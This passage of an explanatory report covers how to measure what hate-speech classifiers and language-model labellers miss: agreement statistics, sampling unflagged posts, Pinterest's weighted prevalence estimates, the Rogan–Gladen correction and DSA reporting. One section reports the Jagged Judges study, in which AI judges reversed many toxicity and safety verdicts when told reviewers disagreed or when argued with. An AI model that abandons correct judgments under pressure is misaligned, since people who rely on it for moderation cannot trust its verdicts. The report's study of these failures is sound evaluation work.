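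Some of these verdicts are easier to defend than Wang and Song allow. HateCheck's definition requires that the abuse target people for belonging to a group. "Woman" is an everyday word for an individual, so a threat against "that woman" does not clearly target her for being a woman, whereas a threat against "that trans person" mentions the characteristic. Swapping the group name can therefore change whether a sentence meets the definition. This doesn't excuse all the misses, since Hy4 also passed "Women are just so sickening", which is plainly about women in general.

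Giving the models HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, did not reliably help. Hy4's gap for women narrowed from 8.3 to 6.7 points, which could be chance. Its gap for immigrants widened from 2.9 to 6.7 points because the definition mentions national origin but not immigration. Hy4's output gave this omission as the reason for not flagging some of the sentences.

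### What counts as a miss when people disagree

HateCheck leaves out disputed sentences, but a test made from real comments has to deal with them. Suppose two people label 100 comments. They agree that 5 are hateful and 85 are harmless, and each of them also calls 5 comments hateful that the other considers harmless. They agree on 90% of the comments. Since each labels 10% as hateful, they would agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82% by chance. Kappa measures how far they exceed this, as a share of the most they could:

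κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

If we treat the first person's labels as correct, the second person missed half of the hateful comments, even though the two agreed on 90% of all comments.

When raters disagree, the label is usually decided by majority vote. In the Civil Comments data used in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, a comment is labeled toxic if at least half of its raters call it toxic. Most comments have four raters, so two votes are enough. Passing a comment that all four raters called toxic is a more serious error than passing one they disagreed on, but both count as one miss. Reporting recall separately for unanimous and divided comments would show the difference.

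The majority label can also change when raters have different information. The original raters saw each comment alone and called 7.2% of about 9,900 replies toxic. Other raters, who also saw the comment being answered, called only 1.2% toxic, so at least five in six of the replies first labeled toxic lost that label. If a classifier passed those replies, the first set of labels would count them as misses, although the second set would count them as correct.

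Röttger (2023), in *Improving the Evaluation and Effectiveness of Hate Speech Detection Models*, argues that dataset makers should decide whether to ask annotators for their personal opinions or to have them all apply one written rule. Disagreement shows how people differ if annotators are giving opinions, but if they are applying a rule, it means that the rule is unclear or someone has misapplied it. A platform testing whether its classifier enforces its policy needs the second kind of label.

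The definition of hate speech a model is given can greatly change how much it misses. The bachelor's thesis *What Types of Hate Speech Samples Do LLMs Struggle With?* (Dragomir, 2026) tested two small models from 2024 on HateCheck with seven definitions. Qwen 2.5 7B missed 3% of the hateful sentences under a definition based on Reddit's policy and 18% under one based on the Croatian criminal code. Its accuracy changed less, from 89% to 81%.

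Dragomir interprets the 18% as a sign that the model was too cautious. However, the gold labels stayed the same under every definition, and some contemptuous sentences may not meet the Croatian law's standard of public incitement to violence or hatred. The model may therefore have been right not to flag them. The law's wording doesn't fully explain the result, because Llama 3 8B did the opposite under the same definition, with its lowest miss rate (2%) and its highest false positive rate (47%).

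Llama misclassified 355 sentences under all seven definitions, and Qwen misclassified 228. Most of these errors were false alarms on harmless sentences, and more than half involved sentences that quote or mention hate to condemn it (195 for Llama and 135 for Qwen). At most 39 of Llama's errors were misses. For these two models, changing the definition could therefore correct most misses on short, mostly explicit sentences, but not their tendency to flag people who object to hate.

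*Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) found that models sometimes rely on a broad notion of safety instead of the definition they are given. A tester therefore has to check that a text breaks the rule in the prompt before counting it as a miss.

### Language models as labellers

Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers increasingly use language models to label text. The models' errors can change a study's conclusions. *"You" Is Not Toxic* compares the labels of Claude Haiku 5.5, a 2026 model, with those of human raters on 1.25 million news comments. Toxicity falls by 0.12 percentage points with each level of replies in the raters' labels but rises by 0.93 points in Haiku's.

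The word "you" largely caused the false rise. Haiku flagged 12% of the non-toxic comments without "you" or a related word such as "your", and 51% of those with four or more such words. These words are more common deep in a thread, where people reply to one another. Rewriting "you" in the third person throughout a sample of the comments removed two thirds of the false rise.

Among comments that no rater had marked as toxic, insulting or otherwise abusive, Haiku flagged 8% of those without the word "you" and 43% of those that used it four or more times. Real rudeness that the raters overlooked is therefore unlikely to explain the increase.

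An example from the paper shows how a labeller with fairly good agreement can invent a trend. Suppose 10% of comments are toxic at every depth, and the labeller always finds 80% of them. It also wrongly flags 5% of the non-toxic comments at the top of a thread, and one percentage point more at each level below. The share of comments it flags at depth *d* is then

0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × (0.05 + 0.01*d*) = 0.125 + 0.009*d*

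The labeller's output shows a rise of 0.9 points per level where there is none, although its kappa with the true labels is 0.58. Errors that were equally common at every depth could only weaken a real trend. Misses can also create a false trend if they are unevenly distributed. If a forum's users switched from slurs to insinuation, the labels from a classifier that misses implied hostility would wrongly show the forum becoming more civil. Overall agreement cannot rule this out, because the error in the trend depends on where the disagreements fall. In the news comments, about a thousand human labels, placed where they would affect the trend most, were enough to reject the rise found in Haiku's labels.

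A labeller's verdict can also be unstable. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study by researchers at Meta, tested nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI on tasks such as judging toxicity and safety. Between 2% and 9% of the verdicts changed when the researchers repeated a question or altered something irrelevant, such as the order of two arguments. Challenging the verdicts had a much larger effect. When the models had to answer yes or no, repeatedly telling them that three independent reviewers disagreed changed 25% to 71% of verdicts, depending on the task. When another model argued against the verdicts and adapted its arguments over ten turns, 62% to 91% changed across all the tasks.

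The researchers chose borderline items, which made the models look less stable. On an ordinary sample from one safety dataset, the share of verdicts changed by scripted challenges was 5 to 13 percentage points lower, although the adaptive persuader did about as well as before. Most automated labelling involves no argument, so the 2% to 9% range is more relevant to it. The higher figures would apply where a user, or a program acting for one, could dispute a moderation decision with the model.

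Between 56% and 63% of the changes under scripted challenges moved away from the gold label, compared with 70% under the adaptive persuader. The paper concludes that the models' tendency to give in outweighs any useful reconsideration. But if a judge was right 60% of the time and changed its yes-or-no verdicts at random, 60% of its changes would also be from right to wrong. The scripted results could therefore occur even if the challenges carried no useful information. Either way, asking a model whether it is sure is a poor way to correct its labels.

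### Blind spots that the labeller and classifier share

The most serious problem arises when the model that supplies the gold labels misses the same texts as the classifier being tested. Suppose a test set contains 100 hateful texts, and the classifier flags only texts that the labelling model also calls hateful:

| | Explicit | Implied | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly hateful | 60 | 40 | 100 |
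| Labelled hateful by the model | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Flagged by the classifier | 57 | 9 | 66 |

Measured against the model's labels, the classifier's recall is 66 / 70, or 94%, but its true recall is 66%. It missed 34 hateful texts. The test counts only four of them as misses and counts the other 30 as harmless texts that the classifier correctly passed. The measured recall is too high because the classifier and the model miss many of the same texts. If the model's 70 labels had been a random selection of the 100 hateful texts, the measured recall would have been close to 66%.

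There is good evidence that different models' errors overlap. All four models in Wang and Song's study were wrong about the same 26 HateCheck sentences, compared with about 2.7 expected if their errors were independent. However, 24 of these sentences abused individuals or unprotected targets, which the models counted as hateful but HateCheck does not, so this is mainly evidence of shared false alarms. The Bengali study described earlier is a clearer example of shared misses, since only human labels revealed that the trained classifier had inherited the chatbots' misses on sarcasm.

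Using a different company's model as the labeller may reduce the overlap but may not eliminate it. Tuzhykov had models from Anthropic and Google write most of the test messages and one from OpenAI check the labels. Tuzhykov mainly reviewed cases where the checking model disagreed or was unsure, so the review was less likely to catch errors that the writing and checking models shared. The results may also depend on which model writes the messages. The service caught 94% of the harmful messages written by Claude and 90% of those by Gemini, but only 19 of 28 written by Alibaba's Qwen. The Qwen messages were a control set, too small and too different in its mix of languages to support a firm conclusion, but the gap suggests that the main results may be too favourable.

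To find hateful texts that all the models pass, people have to label texts that no model has flagged, including some from real traffic. *Jagged Judges* found that disagreement among the nine models was the best of three predictors of which verdicts would be unstable, so a tester with little money might send people only the texts on which models disagree. That would find disputed cases efficiently, but it would leave out every hateful text that all the models pass.

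## Estimating misses in live traffic

A test set can show which kinds of text a classifier misses, but not how many such texts get past it in a day, because the test's makers chose how many of each kind to include. To estimate that number, a platform has to label a sample of its users' actual posts.

### Why flagged items are not enough

Flagged items are the easiest to check, since moderators already look at many of them. Meta samples the content it has acted on and labels each item again as violating or not. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), about 91% of its actions on Facebook and 92% on Instagram were correct at the end of the first half of 2026. These figures measure precision and don't cover posts that Meta left alone.

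Suppose two platforms each receive 10,000 hateful posts a day. The first flags 10,000 posts, of which 9,100 are hateful, and the second flags 1,000, of which 910 are hateful. A review of flagged posts would find 91% precision on both platforms, although recall is 91% on the first and 9% on the second.

A change that makes a platform miss more can also raise its precision. Instagram's precision was a little over 87% in the third quarter of 2025, according to The Post Millennial. The later rise to 92% may have come from better classifiers, but a higher threshold could have had the same effect and would also have increased the misses.

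Meta also publishes a "proactive rate", which is easy to mistake for recall. It is the share of violating content Meta acted on that the company found before anyone reported it. If a platform acts on 1,000 hateful posts, 980 of which it found itself, its proactive rate is 98%, even if another 9,000 hateful posts stay up.

Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. If doctors give the definitive test only to people who screened positive, they find few of the cases the screening missed. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that they will then overestimate the screening test's sensitivity, the medical term for recall. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* suggests also giving the definitive test to a random sample of people who screened negative, large enough to include an adequate number of missed cases. For a platform,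 this means labelling a random sample of unflagged posts.

### The false omission rate and the miss rate

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, took such a sample. They studied Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents post and each agent has a human owner. They wanted to know how often the agents revealed personal information about their owners, such as a job, a home city or an illness. Claude Haiku 4.5, a 2025 model, classified 44,588 posts, and people then checked some of its answers:

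| Haiku's answer | Posts | Checked | True disclosures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, high confidence | 6,220 | 376 | 331 (88%) |
| Flagged, medium confidence | 3,381 | 224 | 132 (59%) |
| Not flagged | 34,987 | 361 | 6 (1.7%) |

Luo and colleagues call the 1.7% a false negative rate and conclude that missed disclosures are rare. But it is the false omission rate, the share of unflagged texts that truly belong to the category. The miss rate is the share of all true disclosures that Haiku failed to flag. To estimate it, we have to scale each row of the table up to the full number of posts:

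Missed disclosures: 34,987 × 6/361 ≈ 580

Flagged disclosures: 6,220 × 331/376 + 3,381 × 132/224 ≈ 7,470

Recall: 7,470 / (7,470 + 580) ≈ 93%

The miss rate is therefore about 7%, four times the published figure. This estimate is uncertain because it depends on six posts. From sampling error alone, the false omission rate could be between about 0.6% and 3.6%, which would mean 210 to 1,250 missed disclosures and a recall between 86% and 97%.

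The paper's main analysis counts only the high-confidence flags, to avoid false alarms. By that standard, the roughly 1,990 true disclosures that Haiku flagged with medium confidence are also misses, which raises the miss rate to about 32%. The paper reports that 14% of posts disclosed something about the owner, but the human checks imply that about 18% did.

The paper's 12% "false positive rate" for high-confidence flags also uses the wrong denominator. It is the share of those flags that were wrong, or one minus precision. Haiku gave high-confidence flags to only about 2% of harmless posts.

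The wrong name doesn't affect the paper's own robustness check, which correctly uses the figure as a false omission rate by randomly relabeling 1.7% of the unflagged posts as disclosures. But a reader who mistook 1.7% for the miss rate would estimate about 130 missed disclosures instead of 580.

The two rates differ most when the category is rare. If 0.1% of posts are hateful, a program that flags nothing has a false omission rate of 0.1% and a miss rate of 100%. The Civil Comments classifier described at the beginning had a false omission rate of 3.3%, since 120 of its 3,686 unflagged comments were toxic, but it missed 38% of the toxic comments.

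### When a sample contains no misses

Reviewers who check a few hundred unflagged posts may find no misses at all. This doesn't show that there are none, but it does limit how common they can be. If a share *p* of the unflagged posts are misses, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

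*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small values of *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the rule of three, which the auditors of the Ash chatbot used. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication.

The resulting bound can be low and still leave recall very uncertain. If reviewers find no misses in 3,000 unflagged posts, the false omission rate is probably below 0.1%. On a platform with a million unflagged posts a day, that still allows up to 1,000 misses a day. If the classifier correctly flags 1,000 posts a day, its recall could be anywhere from 50% to 100%. To show that recall was at least 90%, the reviewers would have to check about 27,000 unflagged posts without finding a miss.

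*SignalCount* (2026) describes a system that estimates how many records in a database match a description. When its sample contains no matches, it reports an upper limit instead of zero. It uses a 90% bound, so the 3 in the formula becomes 2.3, but it never reports a limit below 1%. That may be adequate for counting customer complaints about a product, but for a category that makes up 0.1% of posts, a limit of 1% is ten times the true figure.

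The rule can also set an upper limit on recall. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an automatic quality check on a chatbot that takes food and drink orders. The check raised no alarm in 100 generated conversations, but human review found 23 defects in them, so its recall was probably no higher than about 3/23, or 13%.

Finding enough misses to study is hard because violations are rare. If 0.1% of posts violate a rule, a random sample of 1,000 posts contains one violation on average, and 37% of such samples contain none. If the classifier catches 90% of violations, only about one unflagged post in 10,000 is a miss. Reviewers would have to read about 300,000 unflagged posts to find 30 misses, which would take one person 2,500 hours at 30 seconds a post.

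### Pinterest's weighted samples

A platform can learn more from each label by sampling some items more often than others and correcting for the uneven sampling afterwards. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind that Pinterest had run daily for more than a year. Most content on Pinterest is images with some text, but the same statistical method works for text alone.

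Pinterest measures prevalence as the share of views that went to violating content, so a post that a million people saw counts for much more than one that ten people saw. Each day, the system gives every item that received at least one view a weight:

weight = views × (risk score + ε)

The risk score comes from the classifiers that Pinterest uses for moderation, and ε is a small positive number. An item's chance of selection in each draw, *p*, is its weight divided by the total weight of all items. The sample therefore contains many items that were widely seen or scored as risky by the classifiers. The score affects only the chance of selection and is not used as a label.

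Such a sample contains far too many violations to represent the site, so the system reweights each item by 1/*p*. An item with one chance in a thousand of selection stands for a thousand like it. With a label of 1 for violating items and 0 for others, the estimator is

estimated prevalence = Σ(views × label / *p*) / Σ(views / *p*)

where both sums run over the sampled items. Views cancel out in this version, because they raise an item's chance of selection and its importance by the same factor. Each sampled item then counts in proportion to 1 / (risk score + ε).

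An invented platform with only two kinds of post shows how this works. The value of ε is small enough to ignore:

| | High-score posts | Low-score posts |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Views | 10,000 | 990,000 |
| Total weight | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| Posts in a sample of 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
| Violating posts in the sample | 200 | 1 |
| How much each sampled post counts | 1.01 | 100 |

In the sample, 20% of posts are violating. The reweighted estimate is

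(200 × 1.01 + 1 × 100) / (500 × 1.01 + 500 × 100) ≈ 0.6%

If the platform's classifier flags only the high-score posts, the single violating low-score post is the only evidence of misses. It accounts for 100 of the 302 units in the numerator, so the estimated miss rate, measured by views, is 33%. If that figure is right, about 37% of such samples would contain no violating low-score post, and the estimated miss rate would then be zero.

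Weighting by risk score therefore helps less in estimating misses than in estimating the total. A sample of 1,000 drawn by views alone would contain 990 low-score posts and about two misses, twice as many as the weighted sample. A platform that wants to study misses should reserve part of its labelling budget for low-score posts.

Every item that counts toward the total must have some chance of selection. If the invented platform never sampled posts that scored below 0.1, the estimator would give 40%, the prevalence among high-score posts alone. Dividing the high-score violations by all views, which the platform knows from its logs, would give 0.4%, but this would still leave out every low-score violation, however many posts the platform labelled. No reweighting could fix this, because an item with no chance of selection never appears in the sample. The formula therefore includes ε, which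 keeps the weight above zero even when the score is close to zero. New items with no score yet get an estimated one, such as the day's median.

Dobi and colleagues report that using the risk score increased the share of violating items in Pinterest's samples by a factor of 6 to 11, depending on the policy, compared with sampling by views alone. In a simulation, it made the confidence interval 46% narrower. When they relied more heavily on the score by raising it to the fourth power, a fifth of the sampled items were violating, but the interval was almost three times as wide as with the plain score because a few low-score items dominated the estimate.

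They also simulated a risk score that had become less accurate. The estimates stayed correct on average, and the interval widened by up to 63%. The simulation made the score worse for violating items in general, but did not include a distinct kind of violation that always scores low, as implied hostility often does. In that case, the estimator is still correct on average, but any one day's estimate depends heavily on whether the sample happens to include such an item.

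The system also covers only content that people saw. If a platform blocks some posts before anyone sees them, it has to add a sample of those posts to calculate the classifier's recall.

### Who labels the sample

Pinterest uses language models to label its samples. A model receives the item and a prompt reviewed by policy experts, and returns a label, a short reason and a confidence level. This costs less than a tenth as much as human review. Before Pinterest publishes a new measure internally, it compares the model's labels with the majority votes of three people and tests the model on items labelled by experts. Afterwards, people regularly check a random part of the daily sample.

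Recall varies considerably between models. On one policy, Gemini 3.1 Pro had recall 4 percentage points higher than a single trained reviewer, while Claude Opus 4.6 had recall 14 points lower but also raised fewer false alarms. A majority vote of three language-model labels came within 5 points of the reviewer's recall. Pinterest keeps the absolute figures confidential, so outsiders can't tell how many violations any of these labellers missed.

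Human reviewers miss defects too. In the study of the ordering chatbot, two people independently labelled the same 80 conversations. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9. They disagreed about 8 conversations, and in 7 of those, one person had overlooked a real defect.

### Correcting a total for labelling errors

Even a perfectly drawn sample gives the wrong total if the labels are wrong. Let θ be the true prevalence, *r* the labeller's recall and *f* its false positive rate. The labeller marks a share *r* of the violating views and a share *f* of all the others, so

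measured prevalence = *r*θ + *f*(1 − θ)

Suppose θ is 0.1%, *r* is 0.9 and *f* is 0.1%. Of a million views, 1,000 are of violating content, and the labeller finds 900 of them. It also wrongly marks 999 of the other 999,000 as violating. The measured total is 1,899, which is 90% too high, even though the labeller missed a tenth of the violations.

As with the hypothetical detector of suicidal messages described earlier, misses do not necessarily make the total too low. With the same false positive rate and a recall of only 50%, the total would be 1,499, still 50% too high. Whether false alarms or misses have the greater effect depends on how common violations are. With a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the results are:

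| True prevalence | Measured prevalence | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.19% | 90% too high |
| 1% | 1.00% | Almost none |
| 10% | 9.1% | 9% too low |

At a true prevalence of 1%, the number of false alarms almost equals the number of missed violations, so the total flagged is about right. But about a tenth of the flagged items are harmless, and about the same number of violations are missed.

If we know *r* and *f*, we can solve the equation for the true prevalence. Call the measured prevalence *m*:

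*m* = *f* + (*r* − *f*)θ

θ = (*m* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

In the first example, this gives (0.1899% − 0.1%) / (0.9 − 0.001) = 0.1%, the true figure. The formula is called the Rogan–Gladen correction, after the two epidemiologists who published it in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applied it to language models that grade other models' answers. It may soon be relevant to Meta's published figures, since *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announces that Meta is starting to use AI to measure prevalence.

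*r* and *f* are themselves estimates, and for rare categories a small error in *f* can ruin the result. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues give an example from medicine in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*. A rapid HIV test was positive for 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3%. In an earlier study, the test had detected 208 of 221 infections and given one false positive among 32 uninfected people. Correcting for those error rates lowers the estimated prevalence to 2.4%, but the standard error is 3.7 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate.

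The cause is the group of only 32 uninfected people. If none of them had tested positive, the corrected prevalence would have been 5.7%. If two had, it would have been about −1%, which is impossible.

The same applies to a platform that wants to correct a prevalence of about 0.1%. By the rule of three, a labeller that makes no false alarms on 3,000 harmless items could still have a false positive rate of 0.1%, enough to double the measured prevalence. Pinterest therefore sizes its validation set mainly by the number of harmless items it needs.

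Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected figure. It applies the correction when *f* reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence, or when the gap between model and human labels approaches the smallest change the system should detect. The first condition works only if recall is high. When *f* is at that threshold and recall is 90%, false alarms and misses almost cancel out. If recall were 50%, the true prevalence would be about 1.8 times the measured one, and Pinterest would notice only by comparing model and human labels.

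### When the correction fails

The formula is undefined if *r* equals *f*, because the labeller is then equally likely to mark harmless and violating items. If the two are close, dividing by their small difference magnifies every error in the estimates.

The formula also fails when a check never raises an alarm. For the ordering chatbot, *m* was zero, so the formula gives zero or a negative number, although people had found 23 defects. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a result of zero puts no limit on the true rate. This is right for their check, because its recall may have been zero. But if a separate test had shown a recall of 50%, zero alarms in 100 conversations would have implied that at most about 6% were defective.

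A less obvious failure occurs when the error rates come from different material. Suppose a platform measures its labeller's recall on openly abusive posts and gets 90%, but much of the hostility in its traffic is implied, and recall there is only 50% overall. The false positive rate is 0.1% in both. If the true prevalence is 1%, the measured figure is 0.60%. The correction with the wrong recall gives

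(0.599% − 0.1%) / (0.9 − 0.001) ≈ 0.56%

This is further from the truth than the uncorrected figure, because the correction removes the false alarms but replaces too few of the misses.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a similar problem when language models graded other models' answers to exam questions. On biology questions, one grader, Mistral Large, had a difference between recall and false positive rate of 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B, but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. When Fiedler used the error rates from one model's answers to correct both models' scores, one comparison favoured the wrong model with high confidence. A platform could make the same mistake if it used error rates measured on one forum to compare that forum with another.

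Edwards and colleagues recommend using separate error rates for each group when the rates differ. A platform could do this for each language or forum. Separating explicit from implied hostility is harder, because someone has to recognise the implied hostility before counting it separately. The alternative, which Pinterest uses, is to measure the error rates on a random part of the same sample used to estimate the total, with the same reweighting. The validation items then represent each kind of text in the right proportion, but they may include very few examples of the rare kinds, or none.

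Error rates also change over time, even when the content doesn't. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) reported a higher prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook, and of nudity and graphic violence on both Facebook and Instagram. According to the report, as quoted by The Post Millennial, this was "largely due to changes made during the quarter to improve reviewer training" and workflows, which affected how reviewers labelled the samples. The rise is therefore weak evidence that users saw more of this content than before. A company can separate the two explanations by having newly trained reviewers relabel an old sample and comparing the results.

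Pinterest does something similar when its measure changes suddenly. It reruns the labelling on the same items and sends the violating items that most influence the estimate to experts. Those experts can find false alarms but not misses, because they check only items that the model marked as violating. Only the regular human checks of the whole sample could show that the model had begun to miss more. Those checks must also be recent, because an unchanged model's recall can fall when users replace explicit hostility with implied hostility.

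## What systematic misses do to a monitoring system

A shift from explicit to implied hostility can badly mislead a platform about how much abuse it has. Suppose it receives 1,000,000 messages in spring and another 1,000,000 in autumn, and 10,000 of each million violate its policy. The classifier flags 90% of explicit violations, 20% of implicit ones and 0.1% of harmless messages. Over the summer, many hostile users switch from slurs to insinuation:

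| | Spring | Autumn |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit violations | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| Implicit violations | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| Explicit violations flagged | 7,200 | 3,600 |
| Implicit violations flagged | 400 | 1,200 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 990 | 990 |
| All flags | 8,590 | 5,790 |
| Missed violations | 2,400 | 5,200 |
| Overall recall | 76% | 48% |

In a hypothetical example, the number of flags falls by a third while the number of violations stays the same, and more than twice as many violations get through. Someone who watches only the flags will think the platform has become more civil. The actual SoftHateBench results also show a wide gap in recall between overt and subtle hate.

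Correcting for known error rates doesn't help if the rates are out of date. If the platform measured its recall in spring and still uses 76%, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives an autumn prevalence of

(0.579% − 0.1%) / (0.76 − 0.001) ≈ 0.63%

instead of the true 1%. In spring the formula gave the right answer, so the corrected figure falls by 37%, slightly more than the raw count of flags.

Other common statistics give little warning. Precision falls from 88% to 83%, and appeals should stay about the same because the classifier wrongly flags 990 messages in both seasons. Users' experience gets worse while the platform's statistics seem to improve. If the platform removes each flagged message before anyone reads it, violations rise from 0.24% of the remaining messages in spring to 0.52% in autumn.

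### How the gap gets into new classifiers

Moderators mostly review what the classifier flags. In autumn they would find 4,800 violations in their queue, a quarter of them implicit, compared with 60% of all violations. A company that used the queue to decide which problems need new rules or more staff would underestimate implied hostility.

The gap also carries over to the next classifier if the platform trains it on this traffic. Suppose the developers use the moderators' verdicts on flagged messages and treat all unflagged messages as harmless. Of the 6,000 implicit violations in the training data, 4,800 are then labelled harmless. Leaving out the unflagged messages would avoid these wrong labels, but the remaining 1,200 implicit examples are ones the old classifier already caught. User reports add some that it missed, if a reviewer recognises the hostility.

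Meta trains its moderation models on past decisions by human reviewers, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarizes a *Financial Times* report. The models may miss the same kinds of text as earlier classifiers if few of those decisions concerned posts that no classifier had flagged. But reviewers also judge posts that users report, and a large language model learns about implied meaning from its general training too.

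Language model researchers have often used the same classifier to filter training data and to evaluate the resulting model. Hartmann and colleagues found 29 papers that used Perspective to filter training text and 61 that used it to evaluate models. When developers delete whatever Perspective flags, the implied hostility it misses stays in the training data. If they then score the model's output with Perspective, the same kind of hostility gets a low score, so the model can seem harmless. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for this loop is qualitative, so the size of the effect is unknown.

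### Less protection for some groups

A classifier can protect groups unequally even if its recall for each kind of text is the same for every group. Suppose Group X and Group Y are each sent 1,000 hostile messages, and 80% of Group X's are implicit while 80% of Group Y's are explicit. With the recall figures above, the classifier catches 340 of the messages to Group X and 760 of those to Group Y, so 660 hostile messages reach Group X and 240 reach Group Y.

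Recall can also differ between groups for the same wording, as the HateCheck test with swapped names showed for women. It can differ between languages too. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. At any ordinary threshold, the system would flag the insult only in English.

A classifier that misses hate against a group can also wrongly flag harmless posts by or about that group. Jigsaw's Perspective under-detected hate against marginalised groups but over-flagged African-American English and posts about LGBTQ people. In Jigsaw's early tests, "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Filtering training data with such a tool removes a disproportionate share of these groups' writing, so language models trained on what remains may perform worse for them. Hartmann and colleagues could not establish what caused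 the disparities, because Jigsaw did not document who had labelled Perspective's training data.

### False findings in research

Suppose the platform banned slurs over the summer, and a researcher uses the flags to test whether the ban reduced violations. The researcher finds a third fewer flags in autumn, a difference about 23 times its standard error, even though the ban did not reduce violations. The error comes from the classifier and not from chance, so more data would only make the false result look more certain.

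TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023), in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, use real data to show how a classifier's errors can produce a false finding. They had Perspective label 448,000 reader comments from the Civil Comments collection that people had already labeled. Perspective was 92% accurate, but it was more likely to wrongly flag comments that disclosed a racial or ethnic identity. The researchers then tested how a comment's toxicity related to the number of likes it received and to whether it disclosed an identity. Comments with more likes were slightly less toxic according to Perspective's labels, but the researchers found no such relationship when they used the human labels.

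In another analysis of the same comments, Perspective's errors had the opposite effect and hid a relationship between likes and identity disclosure. The systematic errors in both analyses were false alarms, but unevenly distributed misses can also distort results, as in the example.

TeBlunthuis and colleagues explain that systematic labelling errors can push a result in any direction, and that even random errors can exaggerate an effect when an analysis has more than two variables or uses a model other than linear regression. Researchers often assume that labelling errors can only weaken a real relationship, which would make their conclusions cautious, but that is true for random errors in a linear regression with two variables.

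In a review of 48 studies from 2013 to 2021 that classified text automatically, 85% of the studies reported figures such as precision or recall, but only one corrected its results for the classifier's errors.

TeBlunthuis and colleagues propose a correction that uses human labels on a sample to estimate how the errors depend on the other variables. In their simulations, it was the only one of four methods that worked when systematic errors affected the outcome being studied. Like any such correction, it depends on accurate human labels.

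### The closure of Perspective API

Many comparisons over time rely on Perspective, which Jigsaw will close at the end of December 2026. These comparisons were never as stable as they looked, because Jigsaw retrained the model without giving users version numbers to refer to. Hartmann and colleagues describe what happened when researchers used a later version to rescore the unchanged prompts in RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings for testing language models. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. The ranking of 37 language models in a widely used benchmark also changed.

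Jigsaw had good reason to retrain its model, since slurs and coded terms change. But without dated versions, a researcher who sees toxicity scores fall can't tell whether people have changed how they write or Jigsaw has changed the model.

Replacing Perspective will cause a similar break. Suppose the platform in the example adopted a classifier that caught 50% of implicit violations instead of 20%, with no other difference. The autumn flags would rise from 5,790 to 7,590, and someone could easily mistake this 31% increase for a wave of abuse. To connect the old figures with the new ones, an operator has to run both classifiers on the same messages, and Perspective users have to do this before it closes. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets so that developers can compare later classifiers with it. A newspaper that wants to continue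 its record of reader comments still has to score a sample of them itself.

The obvious replacements have similar weaknesses. OpenAI's free moderation service has a fixed set of categories, and OpenAI can change the model behind the service's standard name, which always refers to the latest version. An operator can keep a copy of a downloadable guard model, but its results depend on the policy written in the prompt, and people seldom keep careful records of prompt versions. Hartmann and colleagues propose an independent public classifier with numbered versions, separate results for each language and funding from several institutions, but they have not built one or estimated its cost.

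### What the EU requires platforms to report

Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), platforms must publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) sets a standard reporting form, which platforms have had to use since July 2025. They must report the accuracy, precision and recall of each moderation system. Platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU must also break these figures down by language.

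Recall should account for misses, but the form specifies recall "for automatically removed content", which includes no misses. Taken literally, the phrase makes recall 100% for any classifier and accuracy equal to precision. In autumn, the platform in the example could report 83% precision and 100% recall, although its true recall is 48%.

A more sensible reading compares the removed content with everything the system should have removed, which requires a platform to label a sample of content that stayed up. The form requires platforms to describe how they calculated their figures, so readers should be able to check whether they labeled such a sample. The form lists the miss rate and the false omission rate only as examples of other indicators a platform may discuss.

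Platforms must also report on the form a measure of users' exposure to illegal or forbidden content, such as its share of all views. This measure is more useful for detecting misses. In the example, the share more than doubles between spring and autumn, so a reader could detect the problem from it but not from the flags, as long as the people labelling the sample recognise implied violations.

Davy, in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, argues that the DSA mostly requires counts of removals and appeals, which can't show whether moderation works. In late 2024, Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled to 66.6 million in a quarter. Appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled, which suggests that Meta was removing more posts that hadn't broken its rules. The figures don't show how many more, because many people never appeal.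 They also don't measure how many violating posts Meta missed.

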